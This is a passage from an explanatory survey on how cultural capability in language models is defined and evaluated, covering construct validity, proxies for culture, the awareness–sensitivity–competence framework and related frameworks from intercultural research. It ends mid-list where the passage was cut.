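# Levels of cultural capability in language models: definitions, evidence and the scope of evaluation claims

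## Why cultural capability has to be defined before it is measured

Cultural capability is an umbrella term for what an AI system can do when culture affects what counts as a good response. Most research on it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in very large collections of text, then train it further to answer requests. The field is growing fast. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) report in *CultureMINE* that a search for "culture" or "cultural" in the main archive of language-technology papers returned more than 700 items from the last two years.

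*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they are from Japan and need help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. Handling this request well could mean getting the facts right, such as the polite forms of speech a junior employee uses to a senior one. It could also mean framing a formal apology as a reasonable way of doing things, not as a quaint departure from the normal way. If the user then adds that the office is small and informal and the colleague is an old friend, the model ought to change the draft.

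A model can easily show one of these behaviours, which Nejadgholi and colleagues call awareness, sensitivity and competence, without the others. It is accurate to say that Japanese workplaces value formality, but a reply that presents this as a rule for all of them, regardless of region, generation or type of firm, starts to stereotype. A model with perfect facts might also return the same stiff draft after being told about the friendship. So a school or hospital considering a model learns very little when the developer describes it as "culturally competent".

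### Constructs and construct validity

Developers often back such descriptions with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. Some of the results are direct observations, such as that a model gave the expected answer to 412 of 500 questions. Evaluators cannot observe competence directly and have to infer it from behaviour. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and they have long worked with constructs such as ideology and democracy. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Even if the 412 correct answers are beyond dispute, they may be weak evidence that the model is competent.

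### Four steps from a word to a number

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided measurement into four levels. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a variant of their scheme to generative AI. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which ties the word to things an observer can see. Indicators are the observable markers evaluators look for, and scores are the resulting values.

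Adcock and Collier used "indicators" both for the markers and for the procedures that assign values to them. Wallach and colleagues place the markers inside the systematised concept and call the procedures (annotation guidelines, scoring rules, automatic classifiers) measurement instruments. They separate the two so that people outside machine learning, such as nurses and teachers, can debate what evaluators should look for without having to critique scoring code, which few of them could do.

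"Culturally competent" has several meanings. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to health care, where it described practitioners who can care effectively for patients with different values and beliefs. In cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies to language models, a person is competent to the degree that their answers agree with those of the group. Many people would use the term simply for someone who knows the customs.

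Systematising the concept means choosing which meaning of it to use. Evaluators might define a competent model as one that changes its replies during a conversation to fit the cultural cues the user adds. Under that definition, a model gets no credit for being able to list every Japanese public holiday. The evaluators then choose markers, such as whether the reply after the follow-up takes the friendship into account and whether it drops the earlier assumption of a formal office without the user having to ask. Nejadgholi and colleagues propose markers much like these.

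Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the markers. Varadarajan and colleagues put health questions to models on behalf of simulated users, each of whom followed some norms of a culture and avoided others. When given the users' earlier conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 adapted to 6.5% of the norms that users followed (the follow rate, F) and 51.7% of those that they avoided (the avoid rate, A). Counting both kinds together gives 28.7%. The benchmark's "cultural competency score" is the harmonic mean, 2FA/(F + A), which is high only when both rates are high, and here it is 11.5%. Both figures describe the same replies, so more data can't settle whether a model that adapts well to only one kind of norm is half competent or hardly competent. That depends on how cultural competence is defined.

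The next step is to choose the instruments, including who writes the follow-up messages and who scores the replies. Japanese office workers and trainers in intercultural communication would each notice things the other group would miss. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, probably cost the least and may need the most training. A second language model, called an LLM judge, can also score the replies. Human scorers need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to reveal ambiguities.

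Evaluators apply the instruments to a sample of conversations to produce scores, and the sample limits what the scores mean. A hundred conversations about apologies in Tokyo offices reveal little about how a model would discuss a funeral in Osaka, let alone one in Lagos. Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise the definition in light of cost and feasibility, so a definition written before measurement may still change once evaluators try it out.

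### What happens when evaluators skip the definition

Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often seem to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Two of their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both come with a high-level definition of a stereotype, but neither definition specifies what an observer should look for in a text. The crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own understandings, which may contradict each other. People disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

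The term "culturally competent" would have the same problem. If the guidelines told scorers only to mark the apology reply as competent or not, one scorer would check the honorifics while another reacted to the tone. The average of their marks would have no definite meaning, and adding scorers would make it more precise without clarifying what it measured. A Japanese reader who thought the test confused politeness with competence would also have no written definition to dispute, only the scorers' habits, which are harder to challenge.

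An explicit definition also gives checks of validity something to work on. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

- Face validity: the definition and the test look reasonable to people who inspect them.
- Content validity: the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and the instruments match the definition. A quiz on holidays fails here as a test of adaptation.
- Convergent validity: the scores resemble those from tests of the same or a similar construct that other people have already validated.
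- Discriminant validity: the scores differ from those of tests for something else.
- Hypothesis validity: the scores bear out what people already know about the construct.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict outside events that ought to go with it, such as complaints from users.
- Consequential validity: the effects of the testing itself are acceptable, including effects on groups that the test leaves out.

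Discriminant validity is a particular concern when measuring cultural knowledge, because a fluent reply in Thai or Korean looks like a knowledgeable one. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked models on factual questions of English origin and on questions that native speakers wrote from local sources, and the order changed sharply. Some of the change may come from how the team chose its questions, since it used three commercial models to gauge difficulty and could revise or replace questions that were easy for those models. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a score on a translated English quiz as a measure of cultural knowledge.

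### How datasets stand in for culture

"Culture" also needs a definition, which researchers rarely give. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the choice of dataset determined what counted as culture in each paper.

Adilazuarda and colleagues call what such a dataset captures a proxy for culture. Demographic proxies identify people by traits such as country, language, religion or ethnicity. Semantic proxies identify a topic, such as food, etiquette or values. Every study has both. For example, a test about Indonesian festivals combines a country with a topic. In a core set of 90 papers, 37 used a region as the demographic proxy, 35 used a language, and 17 used both. The topics were narrower still. Of 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt only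 with emotions and values, partly because the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, offers ready-made questions. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies of kinship, time, pronouns or spatial relations. They also found little attention to caste, which they attribute to the influence of Western debates about diversity on which groups researchers consider.

Proxies are a sensible strategy, as Adilazuarda and colleagues say, and a quantitative study probably could not do without them. Problems arise when researchers treat the proxy as culture itself. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks and named six whose makers treat nations as cultures. One of them, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Several others take the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer, which removes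 disagreement within a country before any model is tested.

Language is also an unreliable proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Clinical norms, available resources and beliefs about illness differ greatly among them. Researchers still use language because every prompt has one, whereas users seldom describe their health system or beliefs.

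The apology request has the same gap. "From Japan" does not specify the user's age, trade or region, or even whether the user works in Japan.

Proxies also favour what anthropologists call thin description, an outsider's report that people of a certain kind do a certain thing. A thick description adds the people's own account of the situation and why they act as they do. A list of facts sorted by country is almost inevitably thin. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) goes further, arguing that culture is something people enact and that a system that learns cultural facts from what people say about a culture learns only stereotypes. That claim seems too strong for the date of a festival but about right for how one person should apologise to another.

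Despite this criticism, Chakraborty and colleagues, who surveyed over 375 papers, more than half of them from 2025, still found language, region, nationality and demographic group used as proxies for culture. They add that these proxies capture different aspects of culture, so a result "across cultures" based on eleven languages is not directly comparable to one based on eleven countries.

### One word for several behaviours

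The names of the capabilities are in no better order. "Competence" is the clearest case:

| Work | What "competence" refers to | How the evaluators measure it |
|---|---|---|
| CulturALL | Solving everyday problems that need local knowledge | Share of short, objective answers that are correct |
| Bhatt and Diaz | Producing culturally relevant text | How stories and answers change when the nationality in the prompt changes |
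| CCBENCH | Inferring and adapting to values that a user only hints at | Harmonic mean of the follow and avoid rates |
| Pothugunta and Lalor | Agreeing with a group's shared answers | Position of a respondent in the pattern of agreement on a value survey |

The best system tested in *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) answered 44.48% of the questions correctly. For that benchmark, the apology would have to be rewritten as a question with one right answer. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) would replace "Japan" with another country and compare the two drafts. Varadarajan and colleagues would supply earlier conversations in which this user defers to seniors, or deliberately doesn't, and check whether the advice fits that behaviour.

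Pothugunta and Lalor's measure does not assess the apology. They build a matrix of how closely each pair of respondents, human or model, agrees, and estimate each respondent's competence from its main factor. They warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority and should not be taken as better cultural knowledge. A Japanese person with unpopular opinions would score low on this measure, however well they knew the country.

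Other terms are used just as inconsistently. Varadarajan and colleagues label their follow rate "cultural sensitivity", while Nejadgholi and colleagues reserve that term for respectful framing. A reply that accommodates a user's dietary rule but describes it as backward could count as sensitive under the first usage and insensitive under the second. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines "cultural awareness" as understanding the context of a task and how that context varies with culture, and puts "cultural competence" in brackets inside the same definition. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) adds "cultural reasoning", and *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) adds "cultural intelligence".

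Some papers explain how they use their terms. Varadarajan and colleagues, for example, define competence in behavioural terms and build their test to match. But even when each paper explains its own usage, differences between papers can cause harm if someone later compares two "competence" scores or bases a deployment decision on the word alone. It is unclear how often this happens. Nejadgholi and colleagues found terms used interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper, but they say their reading of the literature was not systematic.

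Researchers can repair the vocabulary without agreeing on what culture is, an agreement that Adilazuarda and colleagues regard as virtually impossible across studies. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave the definition of culture to others and define only what a system should observably do. This makes the problem smaller, but evaluators who adopt their definitions still rely on proxies and have to decide whether "from Japan" stands for a nationality, a language or a particular kind of office.

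## The three-level definition: awareness, sensitivity and competence

In May 2026, Nejadgholi and colleagues defined three levels of cultural capability. Cultural awareness is stating culture-specific information accurately. Cultural sensitivity is framing cultural difference respectfully in a first response, without treating one culture as the standard. Cultural competence is adapting over several turns as new cultural cues appear. They derived these levels from theories of how people deal with cultural difference, and many of the definition's strengths and weaknesses come from those theories.

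### Three theories of human ability

Milton Bennett, who trained students and professionals in intercultural communication, wanted a way to decide what to teach a group next. Bennett (1986), in *A Developmental Approach to Training for Intercultural Sensitivity*, drew on fifteen years of teaching to describe six stages:

- Denial: people don't notice cultural difference, or they sort it into very broad categories, such as "foreigners".
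- Defence: people notice difference and find it threatening. They run down other cultures or assume that their own is the most advanced. In a variant called reversal, they idealise another culture and run down their own.
- Minimisation: people admit that cultures differ but treat the differences as trivial beside what all humans share.
- Acceptance: people respect other ways of behaving and, later, other values.
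- Adaptation: people can see a situation from within another culture and act accordingly.
- Integration: people's own identity draws on several cultures, with none of them as a fixed home.

Bennett calls the first three stages ethnocentric, because people in them treat their own culture as the standard. In the last three they treat it as one among several, and Bennett coined the word "ethnorelative" for this.

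The usual instrument is the Intercultural Development Inventory, a questionnaire in which people rate 50 statements. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe it as placing people anywhere from denial to integration, but Bennett (2017), in *Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity*, notes that it does not measure integration. According to EduTech Wiki's *Cultural competence/Intercultural Development Inventory*, the 2003 version also combined some of the other stages, with one factor (a group of statements that people tend to answer alike) for denial and defence and another for acceptance and adaptation. Bennett reports that later analysis supported separate stages. The AI definition depends on that separation because it puts acceptance and adaptation in different levels.

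Cultural intelligence is a person's capability to function effectively in culturally diverse settings. The concept comes from business research. Christopher Earley and Soon Ang introduced it in 2003, when companies were losing money on staff who failed in postings abroad. Ang, Van Dyne and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural Intelligence*, describe four parts. The cognitive part is knowledge of norms, practices and institutions. The metacognitive part is monitoring and correcting one's own cultural assumptions. The motivational part is interest and confidence, and the behavioural part is the ability to vary one's words, tone and gestures.

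Ang and colleagues also built the Cultural Intelligence Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 to 7 on 20 statements. One of the cognitive statements is "I know the marriage systems of other cultures." The team wrote 53 statements, had a panel of academics and executives pick the best 40, and cut those to 20 using the answers of 576 students in Singapore. The four-part structure also fit the answers of further samples of students from Singapore and the United States. But it fit poorly when DaSilva (2016) gave an expanded version of the scale to 601 employees of a South African multinational.

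For the 2004 dissertation *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome*, Darla Deardorff ran three rounds of proposals and ratings with a panel of intercultural experts to seek agreement on what intercultural competence is. The points that at least 80% accepted went into a cyclical process model. It begins with attitudes of respect, openness and curiosity, which support knowledge (including knowledge of one's own culture) and skills such as listening and interpreting. An internal outcome follows, a shift in the person's frame of reference that brings flexibility and empathy. The external outcome is behaviour that is both appropriate, meaning it doesn't break rules people value, and effective, meaning it achieves goals they value.

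Deardorff's experts preferred a mix of methods to a single questionnaire, with 18 of 20 accepting case studies and 18 accepting interviews. The Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) offers a scoring guide consistent with this preference, the *Intercultural Knowledge and Competence VALUE Rubric*. Faculty teams wrote it for judging samples of student work on a scale from 1 to 4. Its criteria are based partly on Deardorff's work, and its levels partly on Bennett's.

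### From people to language models

These instruments would reveal very little about a chatbot, because a model's rating of 7 out of 7 for enjoying unfamiliar cultures is hardly evidence that it enjoys them. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore draw concepts from the theories without adopting them whole. They do not assume that a model has attitudes or motives, citing research which suggests that language models have no stable moral stance. They look only for the parts of each theory that can be observed in language.

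The derivation has three steps. The first separates the elements of each theory that only people can have from those observable in a text. The second regroups the observable elements into knowledge, framing and adaptation, as shown below. The third restates those groups as things an AI system does, which gives awareness, sensitivity and competence.

| Theory | Left out | Knowledge | Framing | Adaptation |
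|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's stages | The worldview behind each stage | None | Denial, defence, minimisation, acceptance, integration | Adaptation |
| Cultural intelligence | Motivational part | Cognitive part | None | Metacognitive and behavioural parts |
| Deardorff's process model | Attitudes, internal outcomes | Knowledge | Emphasis on appropriateness | Skills, external outcomes |

Bennett's stages need the most reworking because they describe how people experience difference, so Nejadgholi and colleagues turn them into ways of talking about it. Denial becomes a sentence such as "people everywhere are basically the same", defence one such as "our way is more advanced", and minimisation one such as "deep down, all cultures want the same things". Acceptance and integration appear as openly acknowledging difference and presenting several perspectives.

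Judging intercultural sensitivity from what people say has precedent. In 1986, Bennett taught trainers to recognise the stages by typical remarks. A traveller who found Tokyo no different from New York, because both had lots of cars and buildings, was probably in the denial stage. Someone who said that in other cultures "you just have to be yourself" was in the minimisation stage. The inventory's developers also found that raters could reliably sort interview statements into the stages.

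With a person, though, a remark is only a sign of their underlying stage. Bennett warns trainers that people who claim they can get along with everyone in the world sound adaptable, but further questions usually reveal an assumption that everyone is alike underneath. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the sentence itself, but they lose the information that a person's stage gives about other situations. Bennett observes that people who denigrate one group are likely to denigrate others. One condescending sentence about Japan gives no such grounds for expecting a model to write one about Nigeria, so that would have to be tested.

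The sample sentences also need work before anyone uses them for scoring. Nejadgholi and colleagues give "People everywhere are basically the same" as an example of denial, but by Bennett's account it is closer to minimisation, and two careful scorers could easily classify it differently. This hardly matters if evaluators only count failures, but it would matter a good deal if they reported that one model "denies" and another "minimises". Reversal has no sample sentence, and it may be the hardest to catch. For example, a reply that praises Japanese courtesy as something the selfish West has lost sounds respectful but still ranks cultures.

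### What the derivation leaves out

Leaving out motivation probably matters little. Ang and colleagues studied 103 foreign professionals and found that those with higher motivational scores had adjusted better, according to both the professionals and their supervisors. But when the analysis included all four parts of the theory, the metacognitive and behavioural parts significantly predicted job performance, while motivation did not. An AI system has to perform well but does not have to adjust to life in a new country, so the definition keeps the part of the theory that matters most for it.

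Another result from Ang and colleagues supports keeping knowledge separate. Students who rated their cultural knowledge higher showed somewhat better judgement on written cross-cultural cases, but among the foreign professionals, cultural knowledge had no relation to job performance after allowing for the other parts (standardised coefficient 0.00). The participants rated their own knowledge, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to models. It is still a reason to doubt that a high awareness score implies much about the other levels.

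Attitudes are harder to leave out of the definition. Deardorff makes them the foundation of the process, and 19 of the 20 experts agreed that assessing intercultural competence involves more than observable performance. By that standard, no transcript could establish that anyone was competent. Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that only the behavioural part can be measured meaningfully in an AI system and that anything more would risk overclaiming, which seems right. Calling a chatbot "competent" therefore implies less than calling a nurse competent, and a hospital that reads the word in its professional sense will expect too much of the chatbot.

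The line between attitudes and behaviour is also less clear than the derivation implies. Bennett's stages are worldviews, and Nejadgholi and colleagues keep them because they show up in text, but so does curiosity. The AAC&U rubric gives its top score for curiosity to a student who asks complex questions about other cultures and seeks out answers that reflect several perspectives. A model can ask questions whether or not it feels curious. If they had treated curiosity as they treated denial, asking before answering would have had an obvious place in the definition, instead of having to fit under adaptation.

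The three-level definition also leaves out cultural self-awareness, because its awareness level covers only information about cultures in general. Deardorff's model includes self-awareness in its knowledge component, and Bhatt and Diaz list awareness of one's own position among the agreed components of cultural competence. A language model trained mainly on English and Western text could show an observable counterpart to self-awareness, for instance by pointing out that its advice on apologies reflects American office habits.

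### The three levels

The restated levels are as follows.

| Level | Question | Observable behaviour | Signs of failure | Eliciting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Does the model know? | States practices, norms, histories and forms of address accurately, and tells groups apart | Factual errors, invented customs, distinct groups merged into one | Mainly closed questions, covering many regions and languages |
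| Sensitivity | How does it frame what it knows? | Acknowledges difference without ranking cultures or making a group seem strange | Denial, defence or minimisation; one culture's habits presented as normal | A single open prompt, with intercultural experts judging tone and framing |
| Competence | Can it adapt as the interaction evolves? | Takes up new cues, revises earlier assumptions and stays respectful | Ignores the cue, repeats the old assumption, or corrects it only when told to | A conversation in which the user adds a cue after the first reply |

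Nejadgholi and colleagues also sort existing benchmarks by level, and note that some benchmarks that test competence use a different name for it. The same names also have different meanings in other fields. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) uses all three labels with meanings taken from health and social care. Cultural awareness there means awareness of one's own background, sensitivity concerns building appropriate relationships, and competence means providing effective care that takes account of people's beliefs and needs. In Deardorff's study, 16 of 20 experts accepted a definition in which intercultural sensitivity was a positive emotion towards cultural difference. An evaluator who reports a "sensitivity" score to nurses or teachers will need to explain that it describes wording.

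A stereotype can fall under more than one level. The claim that every Japanese firm is formal is inaccurate, which is a failure of awareness, but it is also a failure of framing. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend stereotype audits for awareness and list a dataset of stereotypes as a resource for sensitivity. They acknowledge that the levels are not rigid and may appear together. This overlap is acceptable, but evaluators should decide beforehand which level a stereotype counts toward. Otherwise, one stereotyped sentence will lower two scores and make the levels look more closely related than they are.

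Nejadgholi and colleagues give very little attention to effectiveness, which is half of Deardorff's external outcome. Their suggested markers for competence, such as repairing an earlier framing without further prompting, all concern appropriateness. The user who needs to apologise to a colleague presumably wants the colleague to accept the apology. A model could respond politely to every cue and still write a message that makes things worse. Evaluators who care about effectiveness would have to add a marker for it, and perhaps ask people in the colleague's position how they would take the message.

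### The spiritual healing example

Nejadgholi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a chatbot for schools, and mention a UNESCO project to develop one in Zimbabwe. In their example, a user asks the chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment.

An aware reply describes the practices, their contexts and the reasoning behind them without factual errors. It might explain that in some traditions an illness can have a spiritual or social cause as well as a physical one, so a healer addresses causes that a clinic does not. It must not invent rituals or suggest that all the communities in question do the same thing. Evaluators could check many of these facts with closed questions, without having the chatbot write a paragraph.

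Sensitivity shows in how the chatbot frames the practices. Suppose it describes them correctly but adds that communities usually abandon them as they become better educated. That framing is a case of defence, because it ranks the communities below clinical medicine. Saying that all parents just want their children to get well, so the differences hardly matter, would be minimisation. Denial would resemble an answer that Bennett imagines from a clinic, "kidneys don't care what culture they're in." Praising healers for an ancient wisdom that cold modern medicine has forgotten would be reversal.

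A sensitive reply doesn't have to endorse spiritual healing, because in Bennett's model accepting a cultural difference does not mean agreeing with it. People may judge a practice negatively, but not just because it differs from their own. Bennett also criticizes people who retreat to saying that nothing is good or bad, only different. So the chatbot can say that some conditions need clinical treatment, and for a school audience it probably should. But it has to avoid treating the people who use healers as backward.

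The user then adds that their own community relies heavily on herbal remedies and rituals, and that some people there worry that modern medicine dismisses them. The first question could have come from a pupil doing homework, and a reply about what "these communities" believe would have been natural, but now the chatbot is talking to a member of one. According to Nejadgholi and colleagues, a competent model adjusts its tone and framing to the user's perspective, recovers from its initial assumptions, and mediates between two ways of knowing about illness, while remaining accurate and respectful.

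In practice the chatbot might stop writing about "them", address the worry about dismissal, and explain how a family could tell a doctor about the remedies it already uses. It could fail by repeating its general explanation in a warmer tone, or by adapting too much and telling a pupil who has just defended herbal remedies that they can replace a clinic. The second reply would fit the pupil's perspective very well, but Nejadgholi and colleagues rule it out by asking for accuracy throughout. They give no rule for harder cases, in which a user hears an accurate statement as disrespect. A scoring guide would have to settle some of those cases before anyone used it on health questions.

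### Behaviour in an interaction

Nejadgholi and colleagues use "capability" for observable behaviour that a particular interaction elicits, rather than a trait the model has in every context. The human theories describe something more lasting. Ang and colleagues treat cultural intelligence as a person's ability to be effective in diverse settings, which can grow with training but persists from one interaction to the next.

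The narrower usage is useful because it makes the eliciting condition part of the result, so an evaluator can't report competence without describing the conversations in which the system showed it. It also suits systems whose answers can change when the prompt changes slightly.

The drawback is that behaviour in one interaction isn't enough to predict behaviour in later ones. A school buying a chatbot, for example, wants to know how it will behave next term with new pupils. To predict this from observed conversations, evaluators need a sample that resembles the future conversations and some evidence that the chatbot behaves consistently across it. The definition provides neither, and perhaps no definition could.

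The paper's usage also departs from the ordinary meaning of "capability", which is what a system can do, including things it hasn't done yet. If the model returns the same stiff apology after hearing about the friendship, it did not adapt in that conversation, but it might have done so with a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything). On the paper's usage, the model lacked the capability, even though in the ordinary sense it may have had it without using it. Nejadgholi and colleagues slip into the ordinary usage themselves when they define each level as "the model's ability" to do something and write about what "a culturally competent model" should do. This is probably just shorthand, but developers use the same shorthand in their announcements, where the reader can't see the definition behind it.

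### What the second turn changes

Sensitivity concerns framing, while competence concerns adaptation. The two also differ in timing. Nejadgholi and colleagues call sensitivity a one-shot property of the model's initial stance, and they hold that only interaction over several turns can test competence. Combining these two differences produces some odd results.

Suppose the user from Japan mentions the mistake at work, the older colleague, the small informal office and the long friendship all in the first message. The model writes a warm, relaxed apology that suits all of it. This can't count as competence, because nothing new came up after the first reply. Sensitivity doesn't really cover it either, since that concerns how the model talks about Japan, and here the model succeeded in fitting the apology to the situation. Yet the same apology would count as competence if the user had split the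 same facts across two messages.

The distinction is defensible, because dropping a mistaken assumption is a different task from never making it. When a user adds a fact later, the model's formal draft is already part of the text it works from and may pull the next draft towards the same assumptions. The metacognitive items on Ang and colleagues' scale describe something similar, such as adjusting one's cultural knowledge while dealing with people from an unfamiliar culture. The behavioural items don't, since people can vary how fast they speak to suit a situation from their first sentence. The derivation puts both kinds of item under adaptation and then requires several turns for all of it, so the definition doesn't cover tailoring a first reply.

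A model might also ask a question before drafting anything, such as how formal the office is. Bennett would count this as a good sign, and gives the example of an American who asks about the difference in status between two people when analysing a communication problem with someone from Japan. Nejadgholi and colleagues include clarification among the ways a model can respond to a new cue, but a question in the first reply responds to a missing cue. In their discussion of limitations, they describe identifying which norms might matter and getting the missing information before answering as a higher level of metacognition that researchers have hardly studied in AI. This is close to what other researchers call meta-cultural competence, which also covers cultures that a model knows little about. A test that scores only the framing of first replies would give such a question no credit, and might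 lower the model's score for not answering.

The opposite case is a model whose first reply is respectful but whose fourth is condescending. This is a failure of framing, but it lowers the competence score because sensitivity covers only the first reply. A low competence score could then mean either that the model failed to use what users told it or that it used the information but replied condescendingly, and these problems would need different fixes.

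Nejadgholi and colleagues describe their levels as a conceptual scaffold that is open to revision, rather than a definitive model. Evaluators can therefore record what kind of behaviour each reply shows and the turn at which it occurs. They can still calculate scores for the three levels from this record, and see which cases are hard to classify. It is a separate question whether the levels form an ordered scale, in which competence implies sensitivity and sensitivity implies awareness.

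### The outsider's view of culture

Nejadgholi and colleagues themselves raise the most far-reaching objection. The three theories come from research on workplaces, education and the adjustment of expatriates, so they are mainly about people who enter another culture. In the Cultural Intelligence Scale, for example, all six knowledge items are about "other" cultures or languages, and all the motivational items concern people from different cultures or life in a new one.

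Many users of AI systems instead want help with relationships inside their own culture. The user who writes that they are from Japan may have worked there for decades and not need to hear that Japanese workplaces value formality. A reply that opens by explaining Japanese culture to them could be accurate, avoid ranking cultures, and still be rather insulting. It would do well by the standards of sensitivity because it openly acknowledges cultural difference, but for an insider there may be no difference to acknowledge. They are likely to notice whether the draft sounds like something a person in their office would send.

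In the healing example, the opening question invites an explanation for outsiders, while the follow-up comes from an insider. An intercultural trainer could judge the first reply well, but the second is harder to judge from outside. The people most likely to notice if it is dismissive are those who grew up with herbal remedies and have heard those remedies dismissed in a clinic.

Nejadgholi and colleagues concede that their definition does not yet cover this. They write that extending it would depend on methods that involve the communities concerned, scenarios built from people's own stories, and evaluators with lived experience of the culture. They also doubt that anyone can know a culture's norms completely, because cultures and cultural groups keep changing. Members of a community often disagree about healers, or about how to apologise to an old friend, so evaluators would also need to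 record which insiders approved of a reply and which did not. Until someone extends the definition in this way, a high score on any of the three levels is better evidence of how a model handles a culture from the outside than of how well it serves the people who live in it.

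## Other ways to divide cultural capability, and what a definition must specify

Nejadgholi and colleagues begin with what a model knows about a culture. The framework that Dev and colleagues at Google Research published in March 2026 begins earlier, with whether culture matters to a request and, if so, which culture. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the papers they surveyed into nine unranked capabilities, such as translation, predicting answers to value surveys and avoiding harm. SocialCC, a benchmark of conversations, has three dimensions of its own.

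### Sensing, scoping and fluency

Dev and colleagues borrow a general definition of intelligence as the capacity to act effectively in changing contexts, because it concerns what a system does rather than how it reasons. They define cultural intelligence as a set of capabilities for detecting that an interaction is culturally sensitive, working out its scope, and responding competently by finding and applying cultural knowledge that is accurate, rich and suited to the situation.

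Cultural sensing is the ability to tell "culturally laden" requests from "culturally agnostic" ones. A question about the boiling point of water is agnostic, while one about a typical breakfast dish is laden. Other cases are less clear. Dev and colleagues count a question about the technical requirements of a posture in Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance, as laden because the dance belongs to a particular tradition. Another rater could easily call it agnostic because the correct answer is the same for every user.

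Cultural scoping means working out which culture a request concerns, or whether the request has a global answer. The cue may be explicit ("in Tokyo") or implicit, such as a mention of the Tamil dish poriyal. It may also come from earlier in the conversation, the user's profile or the location of their internet connection. Cues can conflict, as when someone connecting from the United States calls their home a "flat". If there are no cues, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity rather than default to a Western answer.

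Cultural fluency is producing a good reply once the scope is clear, and it has three parts. Factual fidelity, which Dev and colleagues call "epistemic fidelity", means having accurate facts and enough of them. Representational richness means showing the variety within a culture and between cultures. Pragmatic proficiency means adapting content, tone and register to the people concerned. For each capability, Dev and colleagues suggest indicators and sample probes, including these:

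| Capability | Indicator | Sample probe | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Salience detection | How to address a professor; how to find the area of a circle | Only the first treated as cultural |
| Scoping | Scope resolution | Whether it is polite to finish all your food | Recognition that there is no single answer |
| Scoping | Contextual disambiguation | How to tip a cab driver in Manhattan | New York tipping customs |
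| Factual fidelity | Factual accuracy | An Indonesian New Year's Eve tradition | Correct facts, not a neighbouring culture's |
| Richness | Intra-cultural variance | A typical breakfast in India | Differences between north and south |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Norm adherence | Whether a guest in Brazil could acceptably leave food | A judgement by Brazilian norms |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Cultural adaptation | "No worries" in a formal Japanese business email | Suitable honorifics |

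The indicators are either knowledge-based or perception-based. Evaluators check knowledge-based indicators against an outside source, such as a record of a regional dish's ingredients. Perception-based indicators concern whether a reply is appropriate or fluent, so they need human raters or LLM judges tuned on human ratings. Dev and colleagues warn that without diverse raters, a reply may count as fluent merely because it fits the dominant culture's expectations. They also see an ethical advantage in knowledge-based indicators. These make norms explicit, so developers can decide not to follow a harmful one, whereas a panel's ratings of appropriateness would hide that choice.

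Dev and colleagues report no results for any model, so their paper can't show that the capabilities are separate in practice. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) provides some evidence. They wrote conversations in which a user hinted at their country, for example by naming a shop or giving a phone number in the local format, and then asked about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. A French user should get an answer in Celsius and an American one in Fahrenheit. The best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time after one hint and nearly always after two. These models used that country's units much less reliably. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, the gap closed.

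This supports treating scoping and application as separate behaviours, at least for measurement units, which are an unusually clear-cut part of culture. Miao and colleagues tested fairly small or cheap models, and larger ones had smaller gaps, so the strongest current systems may do better. But evaluators could easily overlook such a failure, because they rarely test capabilities together. In Chakraborty and colleagues' survey, 94% of the papers that proposed an evaluation method dealt with exactly one of the nine capabilities.

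### A map of skills modelled on the professions

In July 2026, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, placed cultural competence in a much larger map of what language models do. The map has 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers. The "primitive" layer contains perception, attention and memory. The "constructed" layer contains language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind, which is working out what others think and want. Cultural competence sits in the "integrative" layer, alongside planning and moral reasoning, because it draws on several of the others. It covers more than the third level of Nejadgholi and colleagues' definition, and has five subskills:

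- Critical cultural self-reflexivity: examining one's own cultural assumptions, privileges and power.
- Contextual cultural knowledge integration: learning and applying a group's norms without stereotyping its members.
- Adaptive communication: adjusting language, eye contact, silence and the use of interpreters to suit a service user.
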